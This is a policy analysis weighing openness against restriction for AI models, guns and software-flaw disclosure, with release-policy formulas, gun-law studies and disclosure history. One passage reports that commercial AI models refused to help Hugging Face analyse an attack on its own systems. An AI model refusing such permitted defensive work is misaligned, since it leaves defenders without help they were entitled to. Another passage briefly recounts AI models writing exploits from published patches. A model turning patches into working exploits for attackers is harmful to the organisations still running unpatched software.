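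Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but if everybody uses the same AI model, they may find many of the same flaws. This favours defenders, because attackers can't use a flaw that both sides know about once somebody repairs it. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. Programmers add them constantly, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them.

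The pattern also requires that a defender can eventually cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defence. If each incoming missile meets one interceptor that works 90% of the time, one missile in ten gets through. A ship with ten interceptors facing ten missiles would take about one hit, but if both numbers rose to a hundred it would take about ten, so more investment on both sides leaves the ship worse off. They left biological attacks for later work, but these look closer to the missile case if attackers can keep designing new germs, because nobody can prepare a vaccine against each one in advance.

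### Commey's model of substitutes

Commey uses a calculation to address whether people would get a technology anyway. In it, a developer withholds a dual-use model it already has. Sophisticated adversaries and defenders both look for substitutes, and each group finds one at a random time.

Each group finds a substitute at a rate λ (lambda), written λS for sophisticated adversaries and λD for defenders. Commey measures time in years, and the average wait is one divided by the rate, so a rate of 2 means six months and a rate of 0.5 means two years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), where e is about 2.718.

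If the developer releases the model instead, everyone has it at once. But release adds nothing for people who would have had a substitute by then. The expected capability that it adds to a group by time *t* is therefore:

Added capability = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

*q* is how useful the capability is to that group. If the technology is equally useful to everybody (*q* = 1), then over one year (*t* = 1), with λS = 2 and λD = 0.5, release adds e^(−2), or 0.14, to the sophisticated adversaries and e^(−0.5), or 0.61, to the defenders. The defenders gain more because the adversaries would probably have found a substitute during the year anyway, while most of the defenders would not.

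Opportunistic attackers rarely look for a substitute, so their rate is close to zero and release gives them nearly the full capability. The order of the other two groups changes if the technology is five times as useful to the adversaries as to the defenders:

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait under restriction | Release adds, if equally useful to all | Release adds, if five times as useful to sophisticated adversaries |
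|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 2 | 6 months | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Defenders | 0.5 | 2 years | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Very long | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

The argument for release depends on defenders being slower than adversaries to find substitutes. If defenders are faster, with λS = 0.2 and λD = 1.5, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders. This could happen where the adversaries are an isolated group and the defenders are well-connected companies.

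These figures measure added capability, not harm. To compare the policies, Commey multiplies each group's added capability by the harm that each unit causes or prevents, and also counts irreversible losses. Leaving those losses aside, consider the case of equal usefulness again. If a unit of capability causes as much harm in attackers' hands as it prevents in defenders' hands, release causes 1.14 units of harm (0.14 plus 1) and prevents 0.61. If opportunistic attackers are only a tenth as effective, release causes 0.24 and still prevents 0.61. The result can therefore depend on opportunistic attackers, such as teenagers, even though most of the argument is usually about states and criminal gangs.

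A hospital may get very little of the defenders' gain. It might wait ten years for a substitute, which makes e^(−λ*t*) large, but if nobody there can run the model, *q* is close to zero and so is the product.

Commey also works out how fast sophisticated adversaries must be for release to be better than control. In a simplified version of the model, with everything else fixed, release wins if λS is above this threshold:

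λS* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

Here ρ (rho) is the discount rate, which sets how much less the future counts than the present. Commey uses 0.35, so harm a year from now counts for about 70% of the same harm today. θ (theta) is how much worse release would be than control if the adversaries had no other route to the technology, divided by the total harm they would do if they had it from the beginning. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35, so release is better when adversaries would find a substitute within about 2.9 years on average. If θ is 0.9, release is better only when they would find one within about four months on average.

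If opportunistic misuse or irreversible damage is severe enough, θ is 1 or more, and control is better no matter how quickly adversaries would find a substitute. If θ is zero or less, release is better even if they would never find one.

If a hostile state already has an equally good model, withholding another copy does not weaken that state, but it may still deprive people who help protect hospitals of a tool. Commey concludes that control is then worthwhile only if the misuse and lasting damage it prevents outweigh the lost protection. This seems right, but it is easy to misapply, because some criminals may have no substitute even when a state does.

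The model assumes that each group's rate stays constant, so someone who has searched for three years is no closer to success than someone who started yesterday. It also assumes that the groups find substitutes independently. A single leak onto the internet would violate both assumptions, because everybody would get the technology on the same day. The model also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, but a criminal might well manage with a slightly worse one.

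### When a head start protects people

In Commey's model, a defender-first window succeeds only if a defender puts protection in place before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of this is:

P = μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

Here μ (mu) is the rate at which chosen defenders turn access into working protection, and τ (tau) is the length of the window in years. The fraction μ / (μ + λS) is the chance that the defender would finish first if there were no deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

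With a one-year window, if adversaries need on average three months to find a substitute (λS = 4) and the defender needs on average two years (μ = 0.5), the chance of success is 0.11. Keeping the window open forever would barely help, because adversaries usually find a substitute in the first few months, before the defender has finished. Doubling the defender's speed would raise the chance to 0.20.

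The outlook is much better with Commey's baseline figures, in which adversaries need a little over a year (λS = 0.95) and defenders about five months (μ = 2.5). A one-year window then succeeds about 70% of the time, and a three-month window 42%. Even with the full year, a hospital that needs two years to install its protection has only a 26% chance of success. A window that works well for a large software company can therefore be too short for a hospital that gets access on the same day.

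Commey sensibly concludes that developers should tie the length of a window to results, such as tested repairs and help for organisations that cannot install them alone, rather than to a date. The formula may also be too generous, since it leaves out repairs that don't work and chosen defenders who leak the model.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) gives a more detailed account of why a head start matters, in which an attacker and a defender can each attempt one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and send it out, then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the repair once it appears, and write a program that exploits it. The attacker's path is shorter, so giving both sides a faster model can help the attacker more.

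Their estimates compare attackers with and without Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld in April 2026. If both sides have the model, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to exploit a flaw, while the defender needs about ten to send out a repair. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attack takes nearly twelve weeks, so the defender usually finishes first.

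In the full calculation, upgrading both attackers and defenders from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, made attacks about a quarter more frequent but hardly changed the defender's losses. Giving defenders a head start was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the simulations, depending on which models Landolt and colleagues compared. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was about 168 days, which made attacks about a fifth less frequent than they would be with an immediate public release.

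These numbers are less reliable than they look. Landolt and colleagues asked five simulated experts to estimate from test results how often each model completes each step, rather than measuring it. All five were versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing different roles. The nine weeks for installing repairs comes from an industry average, which is probably optimistic for a hospital with one technician.

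They also assume that attackers cannot get the new model until the window ends, an assumption Commey drops. At Commey's baseline rate, a sophisticated adversary has about a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 168 days, and at a rate of 4, the chance is about 84%. Their result is therefore a good argument for head starts when attackers have to wait for the public release, but a much weaker one when attackers can steal the model or use a rival's.

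A delay can also protect people who never get early access. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before a dangerous capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to train power grid operators, plan how to recover from attacks, build disease monitoring or stockpile protective equipment. These measures don't require giving anyone the AI model, and they could help a poor country facing an epidemic more than the model would.

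Toner thinks trying to deny a capability forever would fail because the cost of reproducing it drops so quickly. A capability that needs a world-class computing centre today may run on a gaming computer in a couple of years. She compares this to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors there could start by watching a few large plants, but would end up watching anyone with enough land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

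If Toner is right, λS rises over time, and so does the rate for opportunistic attackers, who can eventually run the technology at home. Restriction would then be most useful at first and less useful each year. This favours a temporary delay over permanent control, but only if somebody uses the time. Toner admits that AI may advance too fast for the buffer to be long enough, in which case people could do everything she recommends and still suffer terrible attacks.

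### Which policy did best in the simulation?

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by open release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. For each, he adds up the benefits minus the harm over time and subtracts a one-time loss for damage that nobody can undo. Part of the harm comes from opportunistic misuse. The rest depends on how far attackers are ahead of defenders:

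Gap = Δ0 + qS·XS − (qD + η·n)·XD

Δ0 is the attackers' lead at the start. qS and qD are how useful the technology is to sophisticated adversaries and defenders, respectively. XS is 1 once the adversaries have the technology and 0 before that, and XD is the same for defenders. The defenders' reach, *n*, is how widely they take part, and η is how much extra protection wider participation brings. A bigger gap does disproportionately more harm.

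Commey sets *n*, the defenders' reach, at 0.18 under controlled access, 0.48 during a defender-first window and 1 under open release. Once both sides have the technology, attackers are slightly ahead under controlled access, by 0.10, while defenders are ahead by 0.35 with minimally restricted weights. Much of the case for open release depends on the assumption that it increases defenders' reach more than fivefold. That might be true of the many volunteers who maintain open-source software, but nobody has shown that it is true of people who protect hospitals.

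In the baseline, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse but make legitimate defenders 13% less effective. This tradeoff is worthwhile unless misuse is rare. It would get worse if somebody posted a copy without safeguards that was just as easy to find and use.

With the baseline figures, a defender-first window of 1.72 years did best, slightly ahead of safeguarded open weights. Controlled access was well behind, and minimally restricted weights came last. The 1.72-year figure is not a reliable recommendation, because Commey capped the window at two years and the result is close to that limit.

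He then varied 13 inputs over chosen ranges and found the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations. He also tried wider ranges:

| Policy | Best in this share of settings, main ranges | Best in this share of settings, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window, then open release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

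Which release policy is best depends heavily on opportunistic misuse. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of settings in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. The speed of sophisticated adversaries mattered less. As they got faster, the share of settings where controlled access was best fell from 25.3% to 12.9%. As wider participation brought more protection, the share where safeguarded open weights were best rose from 26.8% to 60.4%.

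Safeguarded open weights won in 43.6% of the combinations Commey chose to try. That share is not the probability that they are the best policy, because he had no data showing that those combinations are equally likely. Controlled access won in 7.7% of combinations when he used narrower ranges and in 32.3% when he used wider ones, a difference that came only from his choice of ranges.

The best two policies were also almost tied in 6.9% of settings. He varied the value of wider participation but never his assumption about how much open release increases defenders' reach, which a sceptic about volunteers would want tested first.

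The simulation does show that each policy can be best under some plausible-looking assumptions. Anyone who says that openness always protects people, or that restriction always does, is therefore assuming something about the inputs and should state that assumption.

### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that a real decision would require and that nobody has measured:

- How long sophisticated attackers need to find an adequate substitute by any route.
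- How long different defenders need to find one that they can legally use, and what it costs them.
- How long defenders take to turn access into protection that works.
- How many people would attack only because a public release made it easy, and how much harm they would do.
- How much extra protection wider participation produces, and whether capability is cheaper to turn into attacks or into defences.
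- How often providers' safeguards block legitimate defenders, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence to themselves.

Restricting what AI models will do can hinder defenders. In July 2026, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an attack on its own systems, though one incident cannot show how often this happens.

The available figures don't directly measure how long withholding a model delays a particular attacker or defender. Researchers can measure how many months open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, but a gang may take more or less time than that to get a working substitute. It might steal a model sooner, or it might download an open one on the first day and take a year to learn how to use it. Similarly, a count of the flaws that defenders have found doesn't measure how many hospitals have installed the fixes.

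Developers are also poorly placed to make these estimates alone, because they have a commercial reason to choose assumptions that favor their own release policy. Commey notes that controlled access protects a company's subscription income whether or not it protects anybody else. Open release can win a company customers and weaken its competitors, while other people are harmed by misuse.

Some of the missing numbers would not be hard to collect. The South Carolina pilot, for example, could record how long each rural hospital takes to repair a flaw after a helper reports it, which would give an estimate of μ for some of the defenders who matter most here. The number of people who would attack if attacking were easy is much harder to find out in advance, and it is one of the inputs that changed Commey's results the most.

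## Does wider access to guns protect the people most at risk of violence?

The claim that a weapon makes the weak equal to the strong is centuries old. A reader's comment on McMahan's *A Challenge to Gun Rights* quotes Thomas Paine, who wrote in the eighteenth century that arms keep "the invader and the plunderer in awe". Paine thought the balance would be the same if nobody had arms, but "since some will not, others dare not lay them aside".

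There is also better evidence on guns than on newer technologies. US states have changed their gun laws in different years, so researchers can compare states, and coroners record almost every death. But deaths are only part of the harm, and a man who shows his wife a gun to stop her leaving may never appear in the figures.

### Huemer's right to own a gun

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2003) defends a right to own a gun in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, and his case does not depend on whether guns reduce crime overall. He imagines a killer breaking into a house where the victim keeps a gun by the bed. Before the victim can reach it, an accomplice runs off with the gun, and the killer stabs the victim to death. Most people would think the accomplice's act nearly as bad as murder, even though he killed nobody.

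Huemer compares a gun ban to tying up a family of five where wolves roam. The person who ties them up is no less guilty, he argues, because he can't predict which of them the wolves will eat. Likewise, Huemer thinks a government that bans guns isn't excused by not knowing which people would have used one to survive an attack.

Most people who believe in rights think a judge should not condemn an innocent man to death, even to prevent a riot that would kill several others. Huemer argues that if disarming a victim is comparable to murder, the same limit applies, so a gun ban is wrong even if it prevents several times as many killings as it contributes to. He accepts that a large enough benefit could override the right. He also considers only a ban on all private guns, so his argument gives little reason to oppose a law that disarms one man whom a court has found dangerous.

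Jeff McMahan, also a philosopher, replied in a newspaper essay, *Why Gun 'Control' Is Not Enough* (2012), that wider gun ownership sets off an arms race. As more people arm themselves, the police become less able to protect anyone, and people without guns have more and more reason to buy them. Eventually everybody is armed and less safe than if only an accountable police force had guns.

In his later essay, McMahan says a better comparison than the accomplice is someone who disarms both the attacker and the victim, and then protects the victim. He points to prisons, where inmates are in unusual danger and guards cannot always be present. Giving inmates guns would make them less safe, and the worst off would be those who had no gun when others did. Outside prison, children and some disabled people would be in that position. McMahan thinks the right of self-defence comes from a more basic right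 to physical security, so a ban that makes people safer does not violate it.

The prison example works partly because guards can search cells and remove weapons. A country where tens of millions of people own guns could not remove them nearly as reliably. Huemer (2019), in *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*, also objects that McMahan's argument requires a ban to make every person safer, which Huemer thinks it plainly would not. He describes a woman whose unstable ex-husband is 70 pounds heavier than she is and has abused her before. The police will not guard her house, and if the law disarms both of them, he can still overpower her.

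This is a good objection to the claim that a ban would violate nobody's rights. But an open market would also let the ex-husband buy a gun, and he chooses when to attack. She would probably be safest if she could have a gun and he could not, which neither a ban nor an open market provides.

### Why estimates of defensive gun use differ so much

Huemer's main evidence for the benefits of guns is a 1993 telephone survey by the criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz, which implied that Americans used guns in self-defence 2.5 million times a year. In 400,000 of these cases, the user thought the gun had certainly or almost certainly saved a life. Huemer points out that if even a tenth of these users were right, guns saved more people than they killed. But a National Academies review cites an estimate of only about 116,000 defensive uses a year, from the government's National Crime Victimization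 Survey.

The surveys ask different people different questions. Interviewers for the government survey ask people about self-defence only if they report being the victim of a crime, so the survey can miss someone who scared off a stranger but didn't think of the encounter as a crime. Kleck and Gertz asked everyone in their sample and counted anyone who had threatened a person they believed was committing or attempting a crime against them. In an argument, each side may believe this of the other. The injury researcher David Hemenway told The Trace (2022), a news site about guns, that most defensive uses happen during arguments.

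*Defensive Gun Uses*, an analysis of another national telephone survey, explains that false reports can also greatly inflate the count. Suppose 200,000 of 200 million adults used a gun defensively last year. If 1% of the others wrongly say they did, because they are boasting or have the year wrong, the estimate would include about 2 million false cases. Even if none of the real users reported what they did, the estimate would be ten times too high. Underreporting could lower the estimate by at most 200,000, because there are only that many real users to miss.

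Repeating a survey does not remove this problem. In *You Got Me*, Cook and Ludwig (1996) report that a 1994 survey implied at least 1.5 million defensive gun users, but they question whether such figures are credible. According to The Trace, the research organisation RAND found the estimate of 2.5 million "not plausible" but thought the government's figure was probably too low. Huemer's discount of nine-tenths allows for people who exaggerated the danger they were in, but perhaps not for incidents that never happened.

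Even an accurate count of defensive gun uses would not show how many people guns protect. Huemer cites data from the government survey in which victims who resisted with a gun were less likely to be injured than those who protected themselves in other ways. But those who reached a gun may have been injured less often because they had more warning or faced a less determined attacker. The count also leaves out people whose attackers were armed because guns were easy to get.

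### Carrying guns in public

If attackers cannot tell who has a gun, they may leave everyone alone, including people who are unarmed. This is the best reason to think wide access protects those who can't use a weapon themselves. The economist John Lott has defended this idea since the 1990s. *Gun Safety* (Lott, 2026) begins with Alessandra Coote, a "petite single mom" in Utah who decided she needed a gun after a man threatened to kill her dog.

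States have given researchers many chances to test this question by changing their laws on carrying concealed guns. Under a "may-issue" law, officials can refuse a permit to carry a concealed gun. Under a "shall-issue" law, they must give one to anyone who meets basic criteria, and under permitless carry, legal owners don't need a permit. According to the Manhattan Institute, only five states had a right to carry concealed weapons at the start of the 1980s. In *Guns in Public*, Parker counts 29 states that have passed permitless carry laws since 2013.

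In 1997 Lott and David Mustard compared crime in US counties before and after states adopted right-to-carry laws, using data from 1977 to 1992. They found that violent crime fell. An ammunition seller's page, *Defensive Gun Use Statistics* (2026), still repeats their estimate that wider adoption could have prevented 1,570 murders, 4,177 rapes and 60,000 aggravated assaults a year.

The effect of looser carry laws on crime is hard to measure because states choose when to change their laws. If a state acts after a surge in crime, crime may fall afterwards anyway. The crack cocaine epidemic also hit some states much harder than others in the late 1980s, and many of the worst affected had kept strict carry laws, which made the states that loosened theirs look better by comparison. In 2004 a National Research Council committee re-examined the data and found that the results depended on which years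 and control variables were included. It concluded that the evidence did not show whether the looser laws increased or reduced crime. One member, James Q. Wilson, dissented because he thought the evidence did show that they reduced murder.

In a 2019 study using data up to 2014, John Donohue, Abhay Aneja and Kyle Weber compared each state that adopted a right-to-carry law with a "synthetic" version of itself, a weighted average of other states whose crime rates had previously moved in the same way. Ten years after adoption, violent crime was 13% to 15% higher in the adopting states than in their synthetic versions. The method accounts for differences that were visible before the law changed, but if something else later raises crime only in the adopting state, researchers using it will wrongly attribute that increase to the law.

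Another 2019 study, *State Level Firearm Concealed Carry Legislation and Rates of Homicide*, covered 1986 to 2015 and found no significant association between concealed carry laws and homicide or other violent crime. But state studies often lack the statistical power to detect even a change of 1,000 deaths a year nationally, as Schell, Smart and colleagues note in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024).

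A model of deaths in all 50 states estimated that gun homicides were 8% higher five years after a state loosened its carry laws. The 95% interval ran from 6% lower to 25% higher. Given the model and its starting assumptions, there was about an 85% chance that the laws increased gun homicides, which is suggestive but far from certain.

As studies have accumulated, RAND has become more confident that shall-issue laws increase violent crime. In April 2020, RAND's *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* rated the evidence for this "limited". By January 2023 the rating was "supportive", according to RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023). RAND (2026) published the fifth and final scheduled edition of its review in January, drawing on 207 studies of 18 types of policy. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, reports that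 this edition found supportive evidence, RAND's highest rating, that shall-issue laws increase total homicides, gun homicides and violent crime. The rating reflects confidence in the direction of an effect, not its size. Many of the studies examine the same changes in law in the same states, so they can share the same errors.

Permitless carry is newer, and earlier studies of it found mixed effects or none. *Jumping the Gun* (Parker, 2026) used monthly police data to compare 11 states that adopted it between 2015 and 2019 with states that did not. In the year after adoption, violent crime rose by 7% and gun assaults by 12%, while assaults without guns did not change significantly. Property crime did not fall, but this is only weak evidence against deterrence, since a concealed gun would not stop someone burgling an empty house.

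The increase began after the laws passed but before they took effect. Parker thinks existing owners started carrying guns early, and national surveys show that the number of people carrying rose from about 9 million to 16 million between 2015 and 2019. But something else could already have been making these states more violent. Parker also followed the states for only a year, and they were less urban than the country as a whole.

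### Living with a gun owner

Many people buy a gun to protect their families. *Homicide Deaths Among Adult Cohabitants of Handgun Owners in California* (Studdert et al., 2022) followed 17.6 million registered voters aged 21 or over, none of whom owned a handgun, for up to 12 years. During the study, 595,448 of them began living with a lawful handgun owner, and two-thirds of this group were women. The table compares these new cohabitants' death rates with those of similar people in homes without handguns.

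| Cause of death | Rate compared with homes without handguns | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide by any method | 2.33 times | 1.78 to 3.05 |
| Homicide with a gun | 2.83 times | 2.05 to 3.91 |
| Shot at home by a spouse or partner | 7.16 times | 4.04 to 12.69 |

Women made up 84% of the people shot at home by a spouse or partner. According to Duff-Brown (2022), who described the study for Stanford, the researchers found no sign that a handgun in the home protected people from strangers. The risk of being killed by a stranger appeared higher, though the difference was not significant.

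Huemer rejects an older statistic that a gun at home is 43 times more likely to cause a suicide, criminal homicide or accidental death than to kill an intruder in self-defence. He rightly points out that a gun can protect a family without killing anybody. The California study avoids this problem because it counts deaths among the people a gun is supposed to protect. If handguns often scared away killers, fewer of these people would have died.

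The absolute risk was small. The Los Angeles Times' *California adults who live with a gun owner face twice the risk* (2022) reports 4.03 extra gun killings per 100,000 people over five years, or about one for every 25,000. That would be about 24 extra deaths across the whole group living with handgun owners.

The main doubt is whether the guns caused these deaths. Violent men may be more likely to buy guns, and some people buy them because somebody has already threatened the household. The researchers had no direct measure of either. AP's *New study finds people who live with handgun owners are more likely to be shot to death* noted that they also could not tell which victims had been killed by the handgun owner or with the gun in the home. If threats from outsiders explained the result, we would expect a clear excess of killings by strangers, but the clearest excess was in killings by partners.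 Violent partners might have killed anyway, though, and a cohort study like this one cannot rule out that explanation.

Swiss evidence also shows who is at risk at home. *Incidence and Risk Factors of Homicide–Suicide in Swiss Households* (Panczak, Zwahlen and colleagues, 2013) covers cases from 1991 to 2008 in which someone killed a member of their household and then themselves. The 85 murder victims were 62 women, 19 children and adolescents, and 4 men. Of the 73 killers, 68 were male. These figures don't show how many victims would have lived if the killer had had no gun.

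Suicide is a danger to owners as well as their families. Duff-Brown reports an earlier finding from the California researchers that women who own handguns are 35 times more likely than other women to die by gun suicide. Some people buy a gun to kill themselves, so owning one does not cause the whole difference. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2026) describes another study in which women living with handgun owners were nearly 50% more likely to die by suicide than women in homes without guns.

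*Household Firearm Ownership and Firearm Mortality* (Morral, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) examined whether changes in household gun ownership came before or after changes in gun deaths in 16 demographic groups. Higher ownership preceded increases in gun suicides, but not changes in gun homicides. This is some evidence that more guns at home do not lead to more murders overall, though killings by partners could rise without noticeably changing the total.

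Huemer leaves suicides out of his calculation, partly because preventing them restricts gun owners without protecting anyone else's rights. That reason is much less convincing when a teenager finds a parent's gun. Safe-storage laws let adults keep their guns, and according to Napoletano, RAND finds supportive evidence that these laws reduce gun suicides, accidental shootings and gun homicides among young people.

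### Disarming a violent partner

A court can also take guns from one dangerous person without taking them from everyone else. Many US states bar people under domestic violence restraining orders from having guns. *Evidence that Gun Laws Can Reduce Intimate Partner Homicides* (Zeoli, McCourt and colleagues, 2018) describes an analysis of 45 states from 1980 to 2013 that compared killings by partners before and after these laws took effect.

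The bans were associated with 10% fewer killings by partners, and with 12% fewer where the law required people to hand over their guns. The Trace (2018) reported no significant reduction where the law did not require this. For killings with guns, the campaign group Everytown cites a reduction of 14% to 16% under surrender laws. The association was also stronger when a ban covered dating partners (13%) and when it applied to temporary orders that a judge issues before hearing the accused.

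Gun bans for people convicted of any violent misdemeanour (a crime less serious than a felony) were associated with 23% fewer killings by partners, while bans limited to domestic violence convictions were not associated with a reduction. April Zeoli's explanation is that people who commit severe domestic violence usually commit other kinds of violence too, so a broad ban covers more of them.

States that ban people under restraining orders from having guns may also pay for more refuges or train their police better, so an analysis could wrongly attribute the effects of those measures to the gun law. Killings by partners are also few enough in a small state that chance can change the figures a lot. According to Napoletano, RAND rates the evidence for these bans as moderate, and as stronger when the law requires people to surrender their guns. Surrender plausibly matters because a ban does little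 to protect a woman if her ex-husband still has a gun.

The woman also has to get the order, whereas keeping a weapon from an attacker normally requires nothing of the victim. Wallin, Holliday and Zeoli (2021), in *The Association of Federal and State-level Firearm Restriction Policies*, point out that these protections depend on using the civil or criminal courts, and that access to them may differ between groups. A woman who is afraid to go to court, or cannot afford to miss a day's work, may get no protection.

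### Whose gun is it?

The evidence that armed people endanger those who share their home or street is stronger than the evidence that they protect them. Relatives of handgun owners were killed more often. Looser carry laws probably increased violence, though how much is uncertain. Taking guns from violent partners probably saved lives.

There is much less evidence about Huemer's threatened woman, who would control the gun herself. The California homicide study excluded handgun owners, and surveys of defensive use can't show what would have happened without the gun. Having a gun may well protect some women in her position, even if it increases their risk of suicide. That possible protection is a reason to let her have a gun, but not to let her ex-husband have one.

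These results don't transfer directly to software, because people can copy software for free. Somebody has to make and sell each gun, so a shop can check the buyer and a court can order him to hand it over. Those controls would not work on a downloaded model. Copying also increases the harm that one attacker can do, since a program that exploits a software flaw can attack hospitals all over the world on the same night, while a gun threatens only the people within range.

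A woman who scares off an attacker with a gun is just as vulnerable to the next one, but when an AI model finds a software flaw, the flaw can be fixed. Wide access to such models could therefore protect people from software attacks even if wide access to guns doesn't protect them from gun violence. Molecular manufacturing could produce weapons or protective equipment, so the comparison with guns applies to only some of its uses. If a nanofactory could copy itself, though, an owner ordered by a court to surrender it could hand over one and keep another.

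## Does publishing software flaws protect the people who use the software?

Someone who finds a flaw in a program has to decide whom to tell. Publishing the flaw lets users take precautions and presses the maker to fix it, but it also shows attackers where to look. Locksmiths had the same argument about flaws in locks in the 1850s.

### The lock controversy

In 1851 Alfred Charles Hobbs, in Britain to represent an American lock company, picked two English locks that people had thought impossible to pick. One was Chubb's "detector" lock, and the other was a Bramah lock that had stood for decades in the firm's window beside an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Some people worried that discussing these weaknesses publicly would help burglars.

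Two years later Hobbs and Dodd, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, replied that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than honest people could teach them. If a lock was weak, its owner needed to know. They compared the worry to an earlier fuss about adulterated milk in London. The milkmen already knew how to adulterate it, so only their customers learned anything from the exposure. The book's preface adds that exposing defects would push inventors to correct them.

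Bramah's firm replied that the lock Hobbs picked was forty years old and had iron sliders, that the firm now made the sliders of steel, and that Hobbs had still needed sixteen days. Another man had kept a Bramah lock for a year and worked on it in the evenings without success.

Hobbs's argument also depends on how many burglars already knew the method. A passage in Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* says that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained it nearly twenty years earlier. Very few people had noticed, "fortunately for our safes and strong boxes", until Hobbs "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it". A published flaw can therefore do little harm for years, until someone draws wide attention to it.

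A burglar who read how to pick a Bramah lock still had to practise, but anyone with a copy of a program that exploits a software flaw can use it immediately. Software repairs spread just as easily, whereas Bramah could not put steel sliders into locks it had already sold.

### From discovery to repair

Under **full disclosure**, the person who finds a flaw publishes the details immediately, even if no fix exists. Under **coordinated disclosure**, the finder tells the maker privately and publishes once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. Under **secrecy**, the finder tells nobody, or only people who will keep quiet.

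Secrecy fails if somebody else finds the flaw or the secret gets out. Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone describe such a case in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. The US National Security Agency knew for years about a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Then hackers leaked a program that exploited it, and the agency had to warn Microsoft, which released a patch. About two months later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw. Computers with the patch were immune, but the attack locked hundreds of thousands of others and caused more than $4 billion in losses.

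Coordinated disclosure is a compromise, and the length of the deadline matters. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu model a public body that decides how long to keep a flaw secret, taking into account how the delay affects the speed and quality of the maker's patch. They conclude that neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication is best.

When the patch is ready, the maker releases it and usually adds an entry to a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The entry lists the affected versions and briefly describes the problem. Each organisation that uses the software must then check whether it has one of those versions, test the patch and install it without breaking anything else.

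The patch itself reveals the flaw. An attacker can compare the old and new code, see what the maker changed, and attack anyone still running the old version. AI has made this easier. Murphy and Stone report that one researcher had GPT-4 analyse a patch and write a program to exploit the flaw it fixed. They add that one of them did something similar for several serious flaws within hours, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, the CVE descriptions and the public record of code changes. Attackers now have much better models than either of these.

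A patch can even help attackers find flaws it doesn't fix. In 2025 Microsoft patched SharePoint, its file-sharing software, and within days Chinese state hackers were exploiting a similar flaw that was still unpatched.

Even a well-staffed company can miss a patch. In March 2017 the US government warned Equifax, a credit reporting agency, about a serious flaw in software it used. Equifax patched most of its systems within days but forgot one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May, and the company took 76 days to notice. They stole records on about 148 million Americans, who could not have installed the patch themselves and mostly did not know the software existed.

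### Does publicity make companies repair flaws faster?

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues used records from CERT, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, and SecurityFocus, a company that published them. They found that disclosing a flaw raised the chance of a patch appearing at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Software makers also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source makers responded faster than others.

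Public disclosure appears to speed up patching. In *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (The Shape of Code, 2016), a reanalysis of flaws from 2001 to 2003, patches for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer than patches for public ones, after adjustment for severity and other differences. A revised model put the figure at 63%. Both models fit the data poorly, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Before adjustment, the public flaws went unpatched for longer, probably because people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and makers fixed those first anyway.

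Private reporting lengthened the wait for a fix by around 90% for the least severe flaws but only 13% for the most severe. This makes sense, since a company has its own reasons to fix severe flaws quickly but may need public pressure to fix minor ones.

### What attackers do with the information

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang measured attacks using 14 honeypots, computers with no real users that researchers put online to record break-in attempts (*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, 2006). They chose 328 flaws at random and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003.

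Publishing a flaw led to more attacks, though the estimated increase ranged from 0.11 to 0.74 a day per computer, depending on the method. The effect of patching a flaw that was already public is less clear. One method showed fewer attacks after a patch and another showed more, and the number fell sharply when the researchers accounted for the time since the patch. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few heavily attacked ones could have changed the results a lot.

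The study also gives some evidence that patches help attackers. When a flaw and its patch were published together, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch to study. But software makers may have been quicker to patch the flaws that attackers most wanted, which would also make the first attack come sooner.

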